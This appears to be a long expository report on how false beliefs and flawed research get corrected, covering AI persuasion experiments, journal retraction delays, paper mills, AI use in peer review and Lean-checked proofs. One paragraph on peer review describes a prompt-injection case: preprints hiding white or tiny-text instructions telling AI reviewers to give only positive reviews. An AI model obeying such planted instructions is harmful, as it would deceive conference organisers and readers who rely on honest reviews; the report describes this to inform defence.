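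These experiments paid people to sit through an argument, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

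Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If these opinions are treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion was less effective partly because the subject rarely came up, and 40% of that group never encountered it. But even those who did changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation.

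The same problem limits corrections by AI. A chatbot that can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory in ten minutes has no effect on believers who never discuss the theory with it. People who ask Grok about a post have chosen to question it, but they may not be the ones who believe it most firmly.

### Does persuasion favour the truth?

If true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, AI persuasion would do more to correct false beliefs than to spread them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 people, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, with most of the model's safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered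 belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance.

People are poor at noticing when an AI makes false claims. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that the AI had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally linked to persuasion.

The truth did have an advantage when developers or users restricted what the AI would argue. When told to use only accurate arguments, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against them. It could still mislead by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories, although three rival models usually complied. People were also more careful about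 what they would share than about what they believed. After hearing the case against a theory, many fewer said they would share a post supporting it, whereas hearing the case for it had little effect on sharing.

Correcting people afterwards also worked well. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims from the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is much better than the one-line retractions in the warehouse studies, probably because the AI answered each false claim in detail. But every participant received the correction within minutes, and someone whom a chatbot misleads at home may never have the second conversation.

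### What a change of belief cannot repair

Sometimes people act on a false belief before the correction arrives. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, recounts that a 2020 rumour that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment in Europe and North America. Persuading an arsonist afterwards that the rumour was false might prevent another fire, but it would not undo the damage already done.

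A correction can come too late to undo a vote or a trade. A voter who learns the day after an election that a story about a candidate was false cannot change their vote. An investor who sells shares on a false report may have to buy them back at a higher price, and whoever bought them keeps the gain. Courts occasionally order a new election and exchanges cancel some clearly mistaken trades, but most people who act on a false claim get no such remedy.

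In these cases, persuasion can have lasting effects even after it fades. In the donation experiment, the AI's influence had disappeared within five months, but the charity still had the money. Similarly, a false claim that changes minds for only a week can decide a close election if it spreads in the final week of the campaign.

When people cannot reverse an act, the speed of a correction can matter more than its quality. Suppose a false story would change 1,000 votes. A correction that convinces half of those voters the evening before the election prevents 500 of the changes, while one that convinces all of them the next morning prevents none. If the same people only held a false belief about the moon landing, the later correction would be better because it would convince more of them.

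## What retraction records show about correction in science

Late corrections can do more good in science than in elections, because scientists may go on using a paper for decades. Suppose a paper's citations have a half-life of five years. About 76% of them are still to come if a journal retracts the paper after two years, and about 19% if it does so after twelve. Retraction records cover only errors that somebody caught and a journal acted on.

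### From complaint to notice

A retraction usually begins when a reader complains to the journal or posts a comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. If an editor decides the complaint is serious, they ask the authors for an explanation or their data. If the problem looks like misconduct, the editor normally asks the authors' university or hospital to investigate, because a journal cannot search a laboratory or question its staff. The editor then leaves the paper unchanged, corrects it or retracts it. A retracted paper generally stays online, labeled as retracted, with a notice giving the reason.

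Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for publishers. Under COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), editors should consider retracting a paper if they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether because of an honest mistake or fabrication. While they wait for more information, they can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers without withdrawing the paper.

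Authors, institutions and journals can all delay corrections. Inman's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* mentions institutions that refuse to investigate or have not finished, and authors who have yet to supply information. Institutions also have a conflict of interest, since a finding of misconduct embarrasses them. According to *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity between 2001 and 2010 lasted 20 months on average, and some took at least nine years. Even a finished investigation may not lead to a correction. *Quality of reports of investigations of research integrity by academic institutions* describes an institution that found improper conduct over authorship but did not announce the finding, and no journal corrected the affected papers.

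### Unnoticed errors and slow decisions

Before a paper is retracted, someone has to notice the error, and then institutions and journals have to act. Better detection speeds up only the first step. In 2000, other researchers pointed out that side effects in trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii varied implausibly little. Investigators did not publicly confirm the fraud until 2012, when they recommended that journals retract 183 of his trials.

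Few studies measure the two periods separately. *Concern noted* gives dates for 62 papers that received an expression of concern before they were retracted. Retraction came an average of 1,775 days after publication, and 299 days after the expression of concern. About five sixths of the delay came before the journal warned its readers. Some of that earlier delay was also due to slow handling, because somebody had to complain and an editor had to consider the complaint before the warning appeared.

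*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* measures how long publishers took to act on almost 900 papers that its authors had reported to them. After a median of more than three years, the publishers had decided fewer than a third of the cases, only 13% within a year. About 85% of the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern, so most of the complaints that publishers decided were well founded. Software that detected every bad paper on the day of publication would have done little to reduce this backlog, because the delays came after the papers were reported.

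### How long retractions take

In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) analysed 25,480 retracted research articles from 1923 to 2023. The mean time to retraction was about 1,045 days, or nearly three years, with a standard deviation of 1,225 days. The standard deviation is larger than the mean because a few retractions took extremely long, in one case 81 years. The median was 640 days, and a quarter of the papers were retracted within 285 days. The article that cited bixonimania was retracted after 488 days, sooner than most.

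Joëts and Mignon estimated that retractions involving problems with data took 51% longer than those in their comparison group of withdrawn papers, while problems with references shortened the wait by 17%. The difference makes sense because an editor can look up a reference but may need an institution's help to check raw data. Retraction Watch, a news site that also maintains the main database of retractions, reports that one journal's editorial with fabricated references lasted only about six months.

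Retraction took 16% longer when the journal or publisher investigated, and it also took longer for papers with more authors. Papers from Eastern Europe took 51% longer to retract than those from Central America, the comparison region. These associations may not be causal, since difficult cases probably both take longer and lead to more investigations.

Joëts and Mignon's finding that subscription journals retracted papers 29% faster than open-access journals looks doubtful. They suggest that subscription journals have stricter editorial standards. But they classed only 841 papers, about 3% of the total, as coming from subscription journals. Most journals charged readers for access during most of the twentieth century, so the variable probably measures something other than whether a journal charged its readers.

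### Has retraction become faster?

An earlier analysis seemed to show that retractions had become much faster. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The average time to retraction was 49.8 months for articles published up to 2002 and 23.8 months for those published later.

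Much of this fall could be due to truncation, because the data leave out retractions that had not happened by May 2012, when Steen and colleagues searched PubMed. A paper from January 2010 could appear in their data only if a journal had retracted it within 28 months, whereas a paper from 1990 could appear even if its retraction took 22 years.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose journals always retract half of their bad papers after one year and the other half after nine. The true average is five years. But among papers published three years ago, we find only the quick retractions, and the average is one year, so retraction seems to have become five times faster although nothing has changed.

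*Retractions in cancer research* reports an extreme example of this pattern, with the average time to retraction falling from almost 24 years for papers published before 1995 to 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004 and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. Joëts and Mignon's estimate that the wait shrinks by 7% with each later year of publication has the same problem. Taken literally, it implies that journals retract papers from 2020 in less than a quarter of the time they took for papers from 2000. But the data behind the estimate end in 2023, so they can't include a paper from 2020 that took longer than about four years to be retracted.

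Grouping papers by the year of retraction avoids this cut-off, because a journal can retract a paper of any age. When Steen and colleagues grouped papers this way, the average time to retraction rose slightly, from 29.6 months for retractions up to 2002 to 33.8 months for later ones. Joëts and Mignon found an overall mean of about 34 months in a much larger database a decade later. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023, and the differences could have been due to chance. These figures give little reason to think that retraction has become much faster.

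A longer average delay before retraction can be a sign of better policing, because investigators who catch a repeat offender often go back through that person's earlier work. In 2011, journals retracted 69 papers by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates, on average more than six and a half years after publication. Those retractions improved the literature but also raised the average delay.

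### The vaccine paper and the Surgisphere papers

On 28 February 1998 the *Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues about twelve children with bowel and developmental problems. It suggested a possible link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. On 22 May 2020 the same journal published an analysis of COVID-19 patients, supposedly based on the records of 96,000 people in 671 hospitals. It associated the drug hydroxychloroquine with a higher risk of death. Surgisphere, a small American company, had supplied the data.

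| | Vaccine paper | Surgisphere paper |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 28 February 1998 | 22 May 2020 |
| Serious evidence against the paper's integrity becomes public | February 2004 | 28 May 2020 |
| Retraction | 2 February 2010 | 4 June 2020 |
| Time before that evidence appeared | 6 years | 6 days |
| Time from then to retraction | 6 years | 7 days |

Many scientists doubted Wakefield's claim from the beginning, and in 2002 a Danish study of more than 500,000 children found no link between the vaccine and autism. But journals do not normally retract a paper just because later research contradicts it. Evidence of misconduct emerged in 2004, when the journalist Brian Deer reported that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who were preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers. Ten of the authors withdrew the paper's interpretation that March, but the *Lancet* retracted the paper only after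 the regulator of British doctors held a two-and-a-half-year hearing and found that the paper's statements about ethical approval and how the children were recruited were false.

Outsiders could check the Surgisphere data in the *Lancet* paper against public records. The paper reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by the data's cutoff date. The paper also had many expert readers, because the World Health Organization had paused a hydroxychloroquine trial after its publication. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter listing its problems. When Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data, the other three authors asked the *Lancet* to retract the paper. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper it had published five weeks earlier, also based on Surgisphere's data.

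The cases differed most in what the journal needed to know before retracting. The Surgisphere authors said they could no longer vouch for their data, which was reason enough to retract whether or not anyone had committed fraud. Wakefield defended his work, and the evidence against him was in children's medical records that readers could not see, so the journal waited for an official finding. A rule requiring authors to let someone audit their data would have made the Wakefield case more like the Surgisphere one.

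The delay also affected how much harm people could undo. The World Health Organization resumed its hydroxychloroquine trial within two weeks. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the combined vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and a retraction could not help children who had already caught measles.

### Attention and citations after a retraction

A retraction usually comes too late to reduce public attention to a paper, because people have already stopped discussing it. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) compared 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 similar unretracted ones, counting mentions on social media, news sites, blogs and reference sites such as Wikipedia. The retracted papers received more attention in the months after publication, including in the news. But 93.6% of them received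 no mentions in the last month before retraction.

Retraction then attracted new attention, but mostly to the news that the journal had withdrawn the paper. That news may reach some of the people who saw the original claim. Peng and colleagues also found that, before these papers were retracted, Twitter users had criticised them more often than similar papers. As with replies to false posts, useful objections appeared long before the official correction.

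Scientists keep using papers for longer, so a retraction has more chance to affect citations. But Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), drawing on hundreds of earlier studies, note in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* that authors still often cite retracted papers approvingly. The *Lancet*'s Surgisphere paper had 1,872 citations by February 2025, nearly all of which must have come after its retraction. Some of those citations presumably warn readers about the case, so the total does not measure how many scientists were misled.

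Memon and colleagues tested a prediction from the model in which only people who have picked up a claim take an interest in its correction. In that model, a delayed retraction works better than a prompt one because more people have heard the claim by then and will pass the retraction on. This suggests that retractions should work better for well-known findings. The researchers matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and field that had as many citations before the retraction. Highly cited papers lost more citations afterwards, and generally a larger share of them, although the difference in share between the two most cited groups could have been due to chance.

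This is not a good argument for waiting. A paper can become well known quickly, as Surgisphere's did, and the time between publication and retraction had no detectable effect on how much attention a retraction received. People also act on the claim while a journal waits, which the model leaves out.

Errors also spread from a retracted paper to the papers that cite it, and then to papers that cite those. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) found that retracted work does more harm to papers that cite it indirectly, whose authors may never have seen the original or its retraction notice. The bixonimania case is unusual because the journal retracted a paper for relying on a bad source, whereas journals usually retract only the source.

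### Whether chatbots recognise retracted papers

People who ask an AI model about research may not learn that a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers and asked whether journals had retracted them. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models, which had no web access, identified only 18%, 16% and 12% of the retractions, and usually gave wrong reasons when they did. All three missed the same 125 papers, so asking a second model would rarely have helped.

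Given the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 sound papers, the models wrongly described a paper as retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers. Chatbots did worse in a test with a more difficult list of references, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list that included 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of the intact ones. They wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of papers by other authors called J. Boldt, which suggests that they were partly judging papers by his reputation.

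Tools that can search do better but are still unreliable. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They gave each tool five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers: give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether a journal had retracted it and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers did so for none, and one of them, SciSpace, included eight of the retracted papers in its overviews without a warning.

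All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and part of the problem is easy to fix. According to an *MIT Technology Review* report quoted by beSpacific, another research tool, Consensus, had cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without mentioning their retractions, but cited only five after the company added better retraction data. An AI tool doesn't need to have every retraction memorized if it looks up each paper before citing it. This could make retractions more effective than they were before AI, since people seldom check every reference. But a lookup only catches papers that a journal has already retracted.

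### Paper mills and AI-generated papers

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fake or very poor papers and sell places on the author list. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, combined several collections of suspected paper-mill articles, for a total of 32,786. They found that the annual number of such papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted papers was doubling every 3.3 years and the total number of scientific papers every 15 years.

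If there were 100 paper-mill articles and 100 retractions in the first year, and each number grew at the rate Richardson and colleagues found, the gap between them would widen faster each year because their doubling times differ.

| Years later | Paper-mill articles that year | Retractions that year | Articles per retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 400 | 188 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 353 | 4.5 |
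| 9 | 6,400 | 662 | 9.7 |

Suspected paper-mill articles already outnumber annual retractions, and many retractions are unrelated to paper mills. Even if retractions began ten times as numerous as paper-mill articles, the articles would overtake them after about nine years.

Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected articles that the researchers could trace, and Richardson and colleagues expect that only about 25% will ever be retracted. The share of all paper-mill articles that journals have retracted is probably much lower. According to The New York Times (2025), the team estimates that there may be 100 times as many paper-mill articles as have been identified. If so, and if journals have retracted few of the unidentified ones, they have retracted only about 0.3% of the total.

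The growth rates are less certain. The collections contain only papers that somebody found suspicious, so more active searching would also make them grow. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud might always have been common and only recently come to light. Growth at this pace can't continue indefinitely, because paper-mill articles would eventually outnumber all scientific papers.

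Journals can check more papers by investigating related ones together. Most retraction notices in 2023 came in batches of more than ten. This works because fraud is often concentrated. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Investigating one such editor can expose many bad papers. The finding also shows that checks can fail because of the editors themselves, even when they have enough time.

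Most of this growth began before people could easily write papers with generative AI. Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found that 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 were tagged in the Retraction Watch database for computer-aided or computer-generated content. An earlier surge had come largely from the publisher Hindawi, which withdrew thousands of papers in 2023. None of the tagged retractions in 2025 were Hindawi's, so the problem has spread beyond one publisher.

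The figure does not mean that AI wrote nearly a quarter of bad papers. A retraction can have several tags, and undisclosed use of AI may be only one of the reasons. Obvious AI text is also easier to catch than a plausible table of invented data. Retractions often take about two years, so many in 2025 probably involved papers written with older models. Newer models leave fewer clumsy phrases, so the share could fall even if more papers contain AI-generated text.

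### What the number of retractions can measure

A rise in retractions can mean that science is becoming much less reliable or slightly more reliable, because the number depends on both how many papers deserve retraction and what share of them journals catch. Suppose journals publish 1,000 fraudulent papers a year and retract 100. If fraud doubles and journals still catch 10%, retractions rise to 200 and the number of fraudulent papers left in the literature rises from 900 to 1,800. If fraud stays the same and journals catch 20%, retractions also rise to 200, but the number left falls to 800.

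Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued that better policing explained most of the growth in retractions up to then. Many more journals had begun to issue retractions, but the number of retractions per retracting journal had not risen. The US Office of Research Integrity had received more allegations but had not found misconduct more often. This was good evidence at the time, but it predates most of the suspected paper-mill articles.

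Rule changes can also raise the number of retractions. COPE's August 2025 guidelines added paper mills and undisclosed use of AI as grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. If editors follow them, retractions for AI use will increase even if authors use AI no more than before.

Comparing similar fields over the same period gives better evidence of real differences in fraud. Richardson and colleagues found that journals issued minor corrections for 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in each of six areas of RNA biology, which suggests that scientists were re-examining each area about equally closely. Yet retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing technique CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% for those on microRNAs and cancer. Different levels of scrutiny are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap,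 so some areas probably contain far more fraud.

We can only roughly guess coverage without checking a random sample of papers closely enough to find the bad ones. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* gives an average of about 11 retractions per 10,000 papers between 2000 and 2024. The researchers who complained about the women's health papers suggest that 5% to 10% of all research papers may be problematic. If they are right, journals have retracted only about 1% to 2% of the problematic papers, similar to the share of flawed stories that American newspapers corrected before social media.

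## Peer review when papers and reviews can be written by AI

Journals retract so few bad papers that much depends on reviewers catching them before publication. Reviewers were missing most errors long before AI could write a paper.

### What reviewers catch

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* describes an experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in which 607 of its reviewers each received three papers. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

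Finding 2.58 errors out of nine is a success rate of about 29%. If three reviewers each independently have a 29% chance of catching a given error, at least one of them will catch it 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous mistakes. Peer review may also help in a way the experiment couldn't measure, since authors may take more care when they expect a critical reader.

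A review at the *BMJ* took a little under two hours, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Reviewers are usually unpaid, so authors who submit twice as many papers take up twice as much of their time without paying for it.

### More papers from each author

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Volunteer moderators check only that a submission is a genuine piece of scholarship and do not referee it, but they were falling behind even on this lighter check. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's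 editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month. But October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only 1%, whereas doubling every two years means growth of about 3% a month. One month is too short to tell whether the cap is working.

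The cap is better targeted than the friction that Twitter applied to all reposts, because it will not affect someone who writes one careful paper a month. But it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, however much good research people are doing. That describes the policy fairly, although moderators' time already limited how quickly papers appeared.

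AI seems to have increased the number of papers each researcher produces. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used software to detect AI-assisted writing in about two million preprints. Researchers who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv than those who did not, and over 50% more on two servers for biology and the social sciences. Some of that gap may be because productive researchers adopted AI sooner.

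Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good writing had stopped being a sign of good work. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to end up in a journal. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship was reversed. Editors use such signs to decide which papers to send to reviewers. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are good, and its editors can quickly reject half of the weak ones. Reviewers then get 650 papers. If the weak papers now read as well as the good ones, reviewers get all 1,000, which is 54% more work even though submissions haven't increased.

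Some conferences have recruited more reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI also tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. The number of papers per committee member therefore fell from about 1.6 to about 1. Recruiting works when the new papers come from new authors, whom the organisers can ask to review, but less well when the same people each write more. Verma adds that much of the work falls to students and junior researchers who are already overburdened.

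Another AI conference, ICLR, may be growing too fast for this. It had 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. If each paper gets four reviews and each review takes two hours, 60,000 papers would need 480,000 hours of reviewing, or roughly 270 years of full-time work for one person.

### STOC's new rules

STOC, the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing, lists 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting. Its organisers report about 800 for 2025 and 2026, without specifying whether that is per year or combined. It is almost certainly per year, because they expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, based partly on increases of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences. Submissions have therefore roughly doubled, which is slightly more than the organisers expected even with new rules meant to limit the number.

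STOC allows each person to be an author on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly to discourage unfinished drafts. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC treats any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower than 1,665.

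The organisers expect people to use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the solution or why anybody wanted it, and this worries them more than the risk that papers will be wrong. The video tests the author's understanding more than the paper's correctness. Recording a competent half-hour talk is hard for someone who has not understood the proof, so the video also restores some of the effort that, as Ma argues, used to act as a filter. However, a correct and important result could lose its place because its author explains things badly.

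STOC also asks authors to disclose any substantial use of AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosures. But these would depend on authors' honesty, and experience with reviewers' honesty is not encouraging.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Researchers at Columbia University, writing in the *Lancet*, searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for such references and found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. Although the 2026 figure covers only a few weeks, a tenfold rise in under three years is too large to be a sampling accident. A paper with one invented reference counts the same as one with twenty, and the count leaves out references to real but worthless sources, such as the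 bixonimania preprint.

Preprints have the same problem. According to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg and others found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-generated work. Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, welcomed the attempt but doubted that punishment could work with so many papers.

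A shortage of checking capacity cannot explain the increase in invented references. *HALLMARK* estimates that checking a reference costs a few cents, so a journal could check a paper with 50 references for a dollar or two, and simple software would do it for less. Reviewers seldom look up references because they assume that the author has read them, which was reasonable until recently. Publishers could stop most invented references before review by checking every submission.

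### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers use AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It classified 21% of them as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, *Nature* reported in November 2025. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but authors had already been complaining of long, vague reviews that asked for pointless analyses.

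Banning AI does not stop all reviewers from using it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it did not allow.

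The choice of policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or on which ones the conference accepted, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is reassuring about limited AI help, but it is weak evidence about reviews that AI writes from start to finish, because neither policy allowed them and so many reviewers in both groups used AI.

In a more direct test at the University of Auckland, AI models reviewed the same ICLR papers ten times. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass it for only about 54% of papers. Human reviewers are not very consistent either. When the NeurIPS conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021, the committees disagreed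 about whether to accept 23% of them.

Shared mistakes among reviewers are a bigger danger than inconsistency. If three independent reviewers each have a 29% chance of noticing an error, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If all three take their objections from the same model, that chance falls towards the model's own chance of noticing the error.

Authors can exploit reviewers' use of AI. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* found 17 preprints on arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, which people would overlook but software would read. They don't affect reviewers who read the paper themselves, and conferences can easily scan for hidden text. But if several reviewers paste the same paper into a chatbot, one hidden sentence could influence all their reviews.

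AI has been more useful when it comments on a person's review. In a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had an AI system flag vague, mistaken or rude comments. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews, and that evaluators who did not know which version was which usually preferred the revised one. The trial measured how clear and helpful the reviews were, but did not test whether reviewers found more errors in the papers.

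### AI as an error-finder

In the 2025 study *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues gave AI models 83 papers with errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among them. An editor using o3 would have had to read about fifteen apparent false alarms for every known error, although some may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded.

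A test later that year went much better. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The two results can't be compared directly as a measure of progress, because the second system got credit for any real mistake, and most were minor. The average NeurIPS paper from 2025 had nearly six reported mistakes, few enough for a person to check, and at this rate about one of them would be a false alarm. Today's models are considerably more capable than either of those tested.

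An editor who receives fifteen false alarms about a paper on an unfamiliar subject may need days to rule them out, while the paper's author can often dismiss each one in minutes. This favours giving error-checking tools to authors before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this and keeps the results from reviewers. When ICML offered the service, 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments.

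Authors who found the tool useful were probably more likely to answer, and the surveys do not report a rate of false alarms. But even if the true share were half as large, the tool would still catch many gaps that reviewers would otherwise have had to find, though it does nothing about authors who do not care whether their paper is right.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write a version that software could check, which took until 2014. Until recently, making certain that a long proof was correct took this kind of effort.

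On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results in mathematics and computer science. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers a standard method gives is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, also with versions for Lean. This result shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

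A proof in Lean is a file of code. A small central program, called the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. The author's reputation and the quality of the prose, which can mislead human readers, don't affect the result. Checking a hundred proofs takes more computing time but no more referees. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small, and many people have examined it.

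What Lean cannot check is whether the formal statement says what people think it says. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes in Lean that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which

(p − q)² ≤ 4

This is right in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero. So 5 − 11 is 0, and the pair 5 and 11 qualifies, as does every other pair in which q is larger. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of an almost worthless statement.

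Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For VP ≠ VNP, this includes checking how the permanent and a circuit (a sequence of additions and multiplications) are defined, and which number systems the statement covers. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the lower bound in Anthropic's proof as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and the weaker one in OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where n is the size of the table. Because the bounds differ, a reader would also have to check that each formal statement contains the right exponent. This work takes skill, but far less time than following the proofs.

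Checking therefore kept pace with some of the most difficult mathematics ever published, at least for results that had a formal version. Only some of the 372 results did, and referees still need to check the rest.

The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies, and it is built around a strange new code that she had never seen. When she asked an AI model for two of the proof's key properties, the model had to put them together from claims scattered across the paper.

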